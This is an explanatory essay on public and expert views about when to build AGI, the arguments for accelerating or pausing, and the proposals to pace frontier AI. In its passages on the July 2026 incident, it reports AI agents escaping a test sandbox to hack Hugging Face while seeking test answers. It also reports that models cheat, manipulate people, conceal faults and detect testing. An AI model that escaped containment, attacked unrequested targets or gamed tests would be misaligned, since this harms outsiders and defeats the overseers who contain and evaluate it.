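# When to build AGI: public and expert positions on accelerating, pausing and never building, and the technical beliefs that go with them

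## What people are asked when they are asked when to build AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all trying to build something like it. Some people want AGI as soon as possible. Others want developers to slow down, or to stop until they know how to control it, and some want nobody ever to build it. People also disagree about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Pollsters and academics have surveyed the general public and AI researchers about this, and the results can look inconsistent because the surveys asked different questions.

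The plainest version of the question comes from Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field asked 111 AI researchers and engineers, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" There were four possible answers. One was "We should never build AGI". Two others accepted AGI, either "Eventually, but not soon" or soon but at less than full speed. The last was "We should develop more powerful and more general systems as fast as possible." The last answer doesn't mention AGI, so someone who thinks AGI is a muddled idea, or a century off, can choose it without wanting AGI.

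### Wanting it and expecting it

Field asked about timing preferences, meaning people's views of when AGI should be built, if ever. A timeline forecast is a person's prediction of when it will be built, regardless of what they want. The two can differ completely. A biosecurity officer might expect AGI in 2028 and want it never to be built, while a retired chemist with a slow, incurable disease might expect it in 2060 and want it now. The word "timelines" can be ambiguous because AI researchers usually use it for forecasts, while Field writes of "desired timelines". A "short timeline" could therefore refer to the officer's forecast or the chemist's preference.

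"Never" is the answer most open to misreading. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints older questionnaires for AI researchers in which "never" was a prediction. In one of them, 21% chose an answer that gave the reason "we will never understand enough", which means they doubted that anyone could do it. Field's "never" is for people who think nobody should build AGI. His four answers have no obvious place for respondents who think AGI is impossible or already exists.

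For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025 when they thought superhuman AI would exist, with answers ranging from "Already exists" to "Never". It asked the same people separately how development should go. Three in ten said that developers should never build superhuman AI, but very few predicted that they never would.

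Some questions fit neither heading. A 2024 survey by University College London (UCL), which Tech Brew (2025) covered, included an undated question on whether AI research will inevitably lead to AGI. A respondent could agree that it will while expecting AGI to take three hundred years and dreading its arrival.

People's forecasts don't determine their preferences about when to build AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that two people who accept identical forecasts may choose differently because they have different values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk.

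### Which AI

Many polls that journalists cite in this debate concern AI in general. For *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Pew Research Center asked whether "AI" is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 63% answered "too quickly". Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a similar worry about the pace of AI development in the US. Respondents could take "AI" to mean a bank's chatbot or a machine that outthinks governments, and a person annoyed by the first can give the same answer as a person frightened of the second. Pew's result is therefore weak evidence about what Americans think of AGI.

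Surveys that do name a more advanced system define it in very different ways. Field defines AGI as AI that does research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics better than the best human scientists, possibly with other abilities as well. A system that made great discoveries in chemistry and physics might well count even if it couldn't run a restaurant. Matching the average professional at every job in the economy would not be enough.

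*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader threshold, "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier survey, fielded in late 2019, that asked about "every or almost every task". The word "almost" makes the threshold much easier to reach if the last few tasks turn out to be the hard ones.

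Questions that sound nearly the same can produce very different dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The researchers can't fully explain the 69-year gap. Only the people forecasting tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the people forecasting occupations had first worked through particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. The comparison covers only forecasts, but if wording can change a predicted date this much, it can probably change a preferred one too.

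Bryson Gillette defined its terms in the most detail. It told respondents that "Expert-level AI" means autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, and that "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also gave examples and some context, including the statement that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman could take months or even weeks. Respondents read this disputed forecast before they gave their preference.

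They also had to imagine an AI with autonomy. Field's definition doesn't require autonomy, which is reasonable, since Field was asking experts, among other things, whether advanced AI will have goals of its own. Sarma and colleagues' working definition of AGI is a system that can do most economically valuable work, and they note that a system could do this without independently pursuing goals, the behavior that worries safety researchers. So a person might consistently welcome AGI under one definition and reject it under another.

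At the other extreme, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, discussed further below, gave respondents barely any definition of AGI. It asked how far they supported banning AGI "that is smarter than humans", so they had to decide for themselves what it would be smarter at.

"Build" is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it later starts to change the economy or the balance of power. Field asked when "we" should build AGI, then described the answers as showing little consensus on when to deploy it. Someone who would let a laboratory build one AGI and study it for ten years before anybody sold access would answer those two questions differently.

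### Three people the scale can't sort

Imagine a civil engineer, a defence official and a cancer researcher, all filling in Field's survey.

The engineer thinks of AGI as a bridge: nobody opens it until somebody has shown that it will stand. If a convincing demonstration of control arrived next spring, the engineer would want AGI next spring, and if none ever arrived, never. "Eventually, but not soon" is the likeliest box to tick, but it records a guess about how long the safety work will take. The engineer's actual view is a conditional prohibition, a ban that ends when developers pass a stated test. A permanent prohibition has no such test, and that is "never" in the strict sense. (A pause halts some kinds of development for a set time or until some condition is met; a slowdown lets everything continue at a lower pace.)

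Many people seem to share the engineer's view, but polls often count them together with people who would never build it. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a summary of the Bryson Gillette poll, combines both groups in a 64% figure for superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* separates them into 30% who said never and 34% who said only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The ban in that article's title is also conditional. The October 2025 statement that those celebrities signed, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. The first condition is technical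 and the second is political, and an engineer might accept only one of them.

In the June 2026 poll behind AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the word "ban" was just as provisional. It meant allowing no systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. Likely voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. Field's survey did not offer respondents a regulated option.

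The defence official would like the whole world to go slower but doesn't believe it will, and so wants their own country to build AGI first. Under Field's question this person probably answers "as fast as possible", because "we" could mean either humanity or the official's country. Grace and colleagues ruled out the second reading by asking what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affects all projects equally. Since the rival would slow down too, the official can answer "much slower". Both answers are sincere, but the four-answer scale can't record a view about who builds AGI, which for some people determines their view on speed. Bryson Gillette asked separately who should determine whether and how development goes ahead.

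The cancer researcher wants much better drug-design software this year and is certain that AGI, as Field defines it, would be a catastrophe. This respondent could choose "We should never build AGI" or, if they read "more general" loosely, the fourth answer, that we should build more powerful systems as fast as possible, even though these two answers are meant to be the furthest apart on the scale.

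### Who answers

The "public" in these polls is mostly American. The "experts" are mostly academics who have published papers about AI, which takes in a wide range of people. The largest of the expert surveys is the UCL one, from O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

| Survey | Who answered | Fieldwork | What the questions concern |
|---|---|---|---|
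| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | Autumn 2023 | Machines better at every task; the pace of AI progress |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI-related papers | June–July 2024 | AI in general; whether AGI is inevitable |
| Field | 111 people with machine-learning experience | A summer fellowship; published 2025 | AI better than the best scientists at STEM research |
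| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults | September–October 2025 | Expert-level AI; superhuman AI |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | February 2026 | AI in general |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters | June 2026 | AI more powerful than today's; AI smarter than humans |
| Labow | US adults | September 2026 | AI in general |

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Respondents qualified if they had a year of postgraduate work in a machine-learning role or one accepted paper. Roughly two-thirds of the sample were academics and 16% worked in industry. About 9%, at most ten people, were AI safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that Field was on.

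O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors found through arXiv, an online archive of research papers, including social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who apply it. Their 7.6% response rate appears to count everyone who started the questionnaire; the 4,260 people in the analysis are about 4% of those invited. Grace and colleagues had a higher response rate, 15%. In all three surveys, people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply, and nobody knows for certain in which direction that would bias the results.

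Researchers dispute what such people are experts in. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the Grace survey treated its respondents as though they had privileged access to the future. Grace and colleagues concede much of this, saying that their respondents know AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting. The problem is worse when respondents are asked when AGI should be built, because knowing how to train a neural network helps them judge whether engineers could switch off an advanced AI but gives them no special authority on how much risk everyone else should bear for a faster cure.

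### Agreement scales and r

Apart from the timing question, Field mostly measured opinions with Likert scales. Respondents mark how much they agree with a statement, here from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researcher averages the numbers. An average of 3 may mean that everyone was neutral, or that half the respondents strongly agreed and the other half strongly disagreed.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a more elaborate version of the same device, with seven points. It has one score for slowing AI down and another for banning advanced AI, so a person could support both, or neither. Each score is the average of three items. The slowdown score includes an item worded the opposite way, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", for which answers are reversed so that a 2 becomes a 6. The ban score combines support for a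 ban on AGI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres big enough to train such systems, and a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AIs. Someone who strongly opposes smarter-than-human AI but is untroubled by sentient robots might answer 7, 7 and 1, which gives the same score as answering 5 to all three.

Field used the Pearson correlation coefficient, r, to see whether answers to two questions go together. It is calculated by multiplying each person's distance from the average on one question by their distance from the average on the other, averaging those products over everybody, and dividing by the standard deviation of each set of answers (a measure of how spread out they are). It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 the answers rise together in a perfect straight line, at −1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. The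 square of r is the share of the variation in one answer that a straight line through the other accounts for. Field's diagram linking beliefs to one another and to timing includes only correlations of at least 0.25, the level at which that share is about 6%.

To calculate r for the timing question, Field had to turn the four answers into numbers, with higher numbers for sooner. If the numbers are evenly spaced, moving from "never" to "eventually", a change of mind about whether AGI should exist, counts the same as moving from "soon" to "as fast as possible", a change of mind about how much to hurry.

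## The case for building AGI as fast as possible

People who want AGI as fast as possible think that developers should build it as soon as they can, without restraint from themselves or anyone else. They would not accept a one-year delay in exchange for any realistic gain in safety. Someone who would accept that delay to make AGI somewhat safer wants AGI soon, which is a different answer on Field's scale.

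Hardly any prominent people clearly refuse the trade. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down together, and the people who rejected the idea included the heads of Meta and Nvidia and the president of the United States. Most of them have taken positions that are milder than wanting AGI as fast as possible, or different from it.

### Four other views

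Some people object only to regulation. They have a view about who may decide how fast AGI is built, but may not care much how fast that is. David Sacks, who chairs Donald Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were welcome to slow down, or even to agree not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to suspending antitrust law for them and to a government approval process that would override product liability.

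Others want their own country to win the race, even if the race is slow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed about China all year. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Huang wants to sell them there. Someone who only wanted AGI to exist as early as possible would sell chips to everyone.

Many people want fast progress with safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects rapid progress to continue but thinks "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) are expensive (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Huang disagrees. He told a conference that companies should "run as fast as they can" and that speed versus safety is "a false choice" (Quiroz-Gutierrez,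 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). But he also said that a company should pause if it notices that a product isn't safe, which suggests that he would put safety first if the two did conflict.

Finally, thinking that AGI is inevitable is only a forecast. Everyone's death is inevitable too, and most people would like theirs to be late.

### Effective accelerationism

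Members of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022, came closest to refusing the trade. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as they can, and many of whom worry about AI. The best-known founder of e/acc, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos".

Early e/acc writers argued from thermodynamics that the universe tends to produce ever more intelligent and energy-hungry forms of organisation, that markets and technology are the latest of these, and that people should hurry the process along. They professed no special loyalty to biological life, and someone who doesn't mind machines replacing people can want AGI quickly however dangerous it is. The weak point is the step from what the universe tends to do to what anyone should do, since a natural tendency isn't necessarily worth speeding up.

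The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a more humane argument for accelerationism and brought it a much larger audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he wrote that people would die if AI were slowed down, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023).

### Delay costs lives

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. AGI would save many people whom nothing else would save in time.
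2. If AGI arrives later, some of those people will die first.
3. Their deaths matter as much as any deaths that AGI might cause.
4. Delay buys nothing worth that many lives.

The argument for speed only requires that the deaths faster progress could prevent count as a reason against delay. Andreessen goes further than he needs to by calling them "murder". By that standard, paying for a concert hall instead of a cancer ward would also be murder.

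The premise in most trouble is that delay buys nothing worth the cost. Another article in Fortune (2023) asked about "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end". If AGI kills everyone, the patients die along with their doctors, so the argument works only for people who already think that a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that delay wouldn't make one less likely. (Some opponents of pauses think that pausing would backfire.)

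An accelerationist can reply that deaths from disease are certain and the catastrophe is conjecture. Someone with a year to live might reasonably take the gamble, but they would also be taking it for a healthy ten-year-old, who has perhaps seventy years to lose and much less to gain from hurrying.

Critics also doubt that slowing down would do as much harm as Andreessen thinks. The same Fortune article questioned whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. Amodei made a related point in September 2026, estimating that companies were using only 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if progress froze. This was a rough guess by someone who sells the technology. It also covers only existing AI, and using that AI more fully wouldn't cure a patient if only AGI could find the cure they need.

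A better reason to doubt the harm from delay is that discovery is only one step in curing anybody. Researchers have to test a drug on people, regulators have to approve it and hospitals have to learn to use it. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, a machine that finds more of them a year earlier doesn't save a year's worth of lives. It might still save many if its drugs failed less often or if it helped to run the trials. Delay probably does some harm, but nobody can work out how much from the number of people who die each year.

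### Rivals will build it anyway

Trump is the most powerful advocate of the race argument. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September 2026, as reported in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The argument is that the United States shouldn't slow down because China wouldn't do the same. AGI would arrive at roughly the same time either way, and American restraint would only change who has it first. Whoever has it first would gain a large and lasting advantage, and it would be better for that to be the United States.

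Even if all of this is true, it's an argument for staying ahead, which may require less than maximum speed. Trump also said that the United States is leading. A country with a year's lead could use some of that time to work on safety. How much time it could use depends on the size of its lead and on whether its rival can copy or steal what it builds.

Amodei accepts much of the race argument. In the essay that set out the September call, he wrote that not building the technology could leave it with "authoritarian powers", but that building it too fast is reckless. He proposed that companies coordinate first, then democratic governments, then authoritarian ones too. To answer him, his opponents need to argue that China wouldn't keep to an agreement, not just that it wouldn't follow a unilateral American slowdown.

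A more basic objection is that winning the race to build AGI is worthwhile only if the winner can control it. If nobody can, it matters little which laboratory it escapes from.

A toy example shows how these points fit together. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5. If both hold back, they share the benefits later and each gets 6. A catastrophe happens with probability *p* if either country races, and subtracts 100 from each country's payoff. There is no risk of catastrophe if both hold back.

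If the rival is racing, holding back gives a country −100*p*. Racing gives it 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is always better, because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way. But if the rival holds back, racing gives 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* and holding back gives 6, so racing is better only if *p* is below about 3.6%. Above that, each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. If a second racer raised the risk of catastrophe by more than about five percentage points, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced.

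The numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree about China's ambitions and disagree about racing, if one thinks *p* is tiny and the other thinks it's 10%. Whether China will "build it anyway" also depends partly on what it expects the United States to do, since a Chinese official who hears an American president promise to win has less reason to hold back.

The best reply is that neither country could be sure the other had stopped. Software is easier to hide than missiles, and a country that cheated successfully would get the payoff of 10. Amodei concedes that cooperation with China would be difficult. The race argument is therefore fairly strong against one country slowing down alone, and weaker against an agreement that both sides could check, if anyone can design one.

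Companies can make the same argument about one another, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Coordination is supposed to solve this, but Sacks accused the companies of wanting to "form a cartel". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused to coordinate, citing liability and competition. Plaintiffs were soon making that argument in an antitrust suit against four rivals, according to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026).

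### The US government in autumn 2026

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) calls Trump an AI accelerationist "from the start", but his remarks that autumn were less consistent than the label suggests. On 13 September he said "we could put guardrails" and also complained that "very negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen. The next day he wrote that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about efforts to limit it (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

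On 29 September Trump announced that he and the leaders of several AI companies had signed an accord. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes internal and external reviews of the technology. In November, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as regulation didn't let China get far ahead. He also wrongly claimed that China had no guardrails. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, although its rules are largely about controlling content.

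His administration hadn't put speed above everything else either. He revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight in 2025, but by August 2026 the government had a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release and had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. A government that wanted AGI as fast as possible would hardly have imposed that ban, whatever the motive. Trump more consistently held that the United States should stay ahead of China and that talk of catastrophe was exaggerated.

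### Fixing the dangers as they appear

Both arguments so far rely on the belief that AGI won't be very dangerous. The most distinguished defender of this belief is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and later founded the company AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also opposes slowing development.

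The more careful version of this view admits that AI will cause problems and holds that engineers can deal with them along the way:

1. Dangerous faults show up early, while the damage they do is still small.
2. Developers notice these faults and have good reason to fix them.
3. The repairs keep working as the systems become more capable.
4. So nobody needs to slow down in advance.

LeCun defends the claim that faults show up early. In Seoul in October, he argued that AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and dominate people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception is awkward for his argument because AI is itself software, and one of Amodei's reasons for slowing down was that AI is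 getting better at building the next generation of AI.

Zuckerberg argues that companies will make their agents more obedient in order to sell them, because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them." He says legal liability gives companies another incentive. He added that Meta had held back its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to wait.

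In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. LeCun called this "totally preventable" and said the agents had done exactly what OpenAI asked, inside badly designed sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running software safely). Amodei said they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

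Both descriptions could be true if the agents were pursuing the task OpenAI gave them in ways that OpenAI hadn't thought to rule out. That would be less reassuring than LeCun makes it sound, because a more capable agent can find more of these ways. It also isn't much comfort that somebody could have prevented the attack, since nobody did. The approach relies on AI laboratories to notice and repair faults, and LeCun thinks many of them lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

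Market pressure also has limits. Customers can't punish a fault that an agent conceals. The pressure also works best on faults that annoy customers, and those agents harmed Hugging Face, an outsider. Liability is supposed to protect outsiders, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and Amodei estimated that a swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The usual reply is that every powerful technology began with accidents. LeCun told the audience in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. But regulators have to certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, so the comparison supports something much closer to the approval process that Sacks rejected. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and change the next aircraft, which no one could do after an AI accident that killed everyone.

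This argument is persuasive for visible, limited failures, and most technology has developed by fixing failures of that kind. It is much weaker for a system that hides its faults or does irreversible damage the first time it fails. Repairs may also not carry over to more capable systems, and LeCun's point about gradual progress doesn't settle whether they will.

Even where the argument succeeds, it supports stopping when something goes wrong, as Meta did for several months with Muse, rather than building at maximum speed. In ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Zuckerberg goes further and urges companies to put most of their computing power into serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. Someone could reject the September call outright and still want AGI later than the fastest company could build it.

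### Doubting catastrophe without wanting speed

The views of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor help test whether people who doubt catastrophe should want AGI as fast as possible. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They consider catastrophic misalignment highly speculative and expect people to keep control of advanced AI through familiar means, such as monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes. They also oppose drastic measures to stop the technology from spreading, partly because such measures would concentrate power. They share much of LeCun's view of the dangers.

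Yet Narayanan and Kapoor don't urge maximum speed, because they think AI's effects depend on how fast institutions adapt. A new method may arrive quickly, but turning it into products and reorganising work around them can take decades. Factory owners needed about forty years to redesign their buildings and working methods around electric motors. If AI spreads like that, reaching AGI a year earlier saves few lives that year and doesn't give any country a decisive victory. They also worry about less dramatic harms, including inequality and the erosion of trust, and want governments to prepare by gathering evidence, requiring transparency and making society more resilient.

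The most obvious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that some uses of AI don't require institutions to adopt it first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need the company to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will use AI as well, but then safety depends on defenders adopting it as quickly as attackers do.

Their essay also exposes a tension in the case for speed. To want AGI as fast as possible for the sake of the people it would save, a person has to believe both that it will transform medicine within a few years and that it will be about as manageable as a jet. Both could be true, since a very powerful tool could be easy to control. But arguments for one belief often weaken the other, because the more AI resembles earlier technologies, the easier it is to believe that engineers will manage it, and the less anyone gains by hurrying.

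## The case for slowing down or pausing

Most people who want to delay AGI don't object to AGI itself. They think nobody knows how to control it yet, but somebody might find out given time. They disagree about what should stop in the meantime and what should have to happen before it resumes.

Suppose a company plans to start training its next model on 1 March. Under a slowdown it still trains the model, but perhaps in June, after three more months of testing the last one. Under a six-month pause it starts on 1 September, whatever anyone has learned by then. Under a conditional prohibition it starts when it passes the test, which might be in April or never. Some people would rather let the company start on time and call a halt later, just before or just after somebody builds AGI. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended a version of this.)

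Waiting until the last moment to pause would let researchers study something close to AGI, and patients waiting for new treatments would lose less time. But companies would have to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. They would also have to agree that they had reached AGI, which is hard while they define it differently. A company that stops just after reaching AGI would already own a system that it may not know how to control. It could use that system for safety research, but someone would have to check the system's work.

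### What each proposal would halt

Four proposals have received most of the attention. The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter in March 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow down together. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on capability.

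| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model | At least six months | The calendar |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing outright; companies would improve their models more slowly | No stated period | No stated end; outside evaluators would confirm that companies had taken enough time over safety |
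| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Progress past an agreed level of capability | Until developers pass a test, then again at the next level | A demonstration of sufficient safeguards |

More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed it, had incorporated his AI company, xAI, two weeks earlier. Altman said that April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so OpenAI could probably have complied easily, whereas its rivals would have had to hold off on overtaking it. The signatories wanted developers to use the six months to write safety protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". More than three years later, nobody has written such protocols, which suggests that six months was too short.

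The 2025 statement covers only superintelligence, so someone could sign it and welcome AGI without contradiction. But developers find out how capable a model is by training it. A company that wanted to be sure of staying below superintelligence would therefore have to leave a safety margin, and the statement's one-sentence demand doesn't specify how large it should be.

Amodei asked for something much milder than either. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step straight away, whatever its rivals did,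 but did not promise to slow down alone.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Musk both endorsed the essay within hours, and adds that Anthropic rents a lot of data-centre capacity from Musk. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already agreed with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in January that a slower pace would be better. Finke (2026) recounts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that both men doubted an international agreement was feasible.

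Amodei came to support a slowdown less than seven weeks after asking only for the tools to make one possible. In July he and more than 1,200 other employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build those tools in case the world ever needed a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

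### Limits on capability

Altman and Brockman propose that developers stop at each level of capability until they have shown that their safeguards are good enough for the next one. This would be a mild slowdown if the tests were easy, or a ban if nobody could pass one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, but also that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

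They want to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a researcher shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability *p* it gave to each piece that came next. The average of −ln *p* is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely pieces. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

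OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who thinks it "directionally much better than just compute". Perplexity reflects at least some of the gains that developers make by using the same chips more efficiently, which a limit on computing power misses.

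Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that the score describes a model after the first stage of its training, when it has learned to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing things well, and it gets better at writing code and solving scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could use its computers for the second stage instead and build a much more capable model without breaking the rule. Kaplan expects such a limit to push companies in that direction, and thinks the measure is easy to game.

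The proposal also leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That's a bit unfair, because Altman and Brockman do tie the first limit to a test of whether people can still monitor what models do. That test could stop a company if an outsider applied it, but if each company judges itself, Downes is probably right.

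### Whether safety work is behind

Supporters of these proposals give much the same argument for waiting. They argue that companies are learning to make AI more capable faster than they are learning to make it safe, and that researchers would use extra time to catch up on safety. They also argue that enough developers would slow down together to keep the careful ones from falling behind.

Some of the best evidence that safety work is behind comes from the people doing it. Pachocki wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend.) His statement is credible partly because a chief scientist has little commercial reason to say that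 his company hasn't solved this.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss as opinion. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and went to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own tests until days later. So OpenAI had models that could escape from a test environment before it could reliably detect an escape.

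Critics suspect the companies' motives. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei had made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. A rule that slows everyone down does tend to benefit whoever is ahead. But Amodei could be self-interested and still be correct, and the Hugging Face attack happened whether or not Anthropic profits from people worrying about it.

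Nobody has shown very well that the gap between capability and alignment is growing. Researchers can measure capability over time, but they have no accepted measure of alignment to compare it with. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is an early attempt at something like this. The company reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee what its agents do, and how it divides its computing power. If AI did more and more of the research while oversight did not improve, outsiders could see oversight falling behind. But good oversight of an agent's actions wouldn't prove that the agent had the right aims.

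There is some reason to expect the gap between capability and safety research to widen. AI now does a good deal of AI research, and it helps most where it can try something, get a score and try again. Capability research has more of these scores than safety research, where the scores may also be misleading if a model can tell it is being tested. But AI could speed up safety research too, and if it helped there just as much, the gap wouldn't grow for this reason.

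### Whether anyone would use the time

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter made little sense because researchers couldn't have done much with a pause then. Models that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can cheat, manipulate people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have plenty to examine. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

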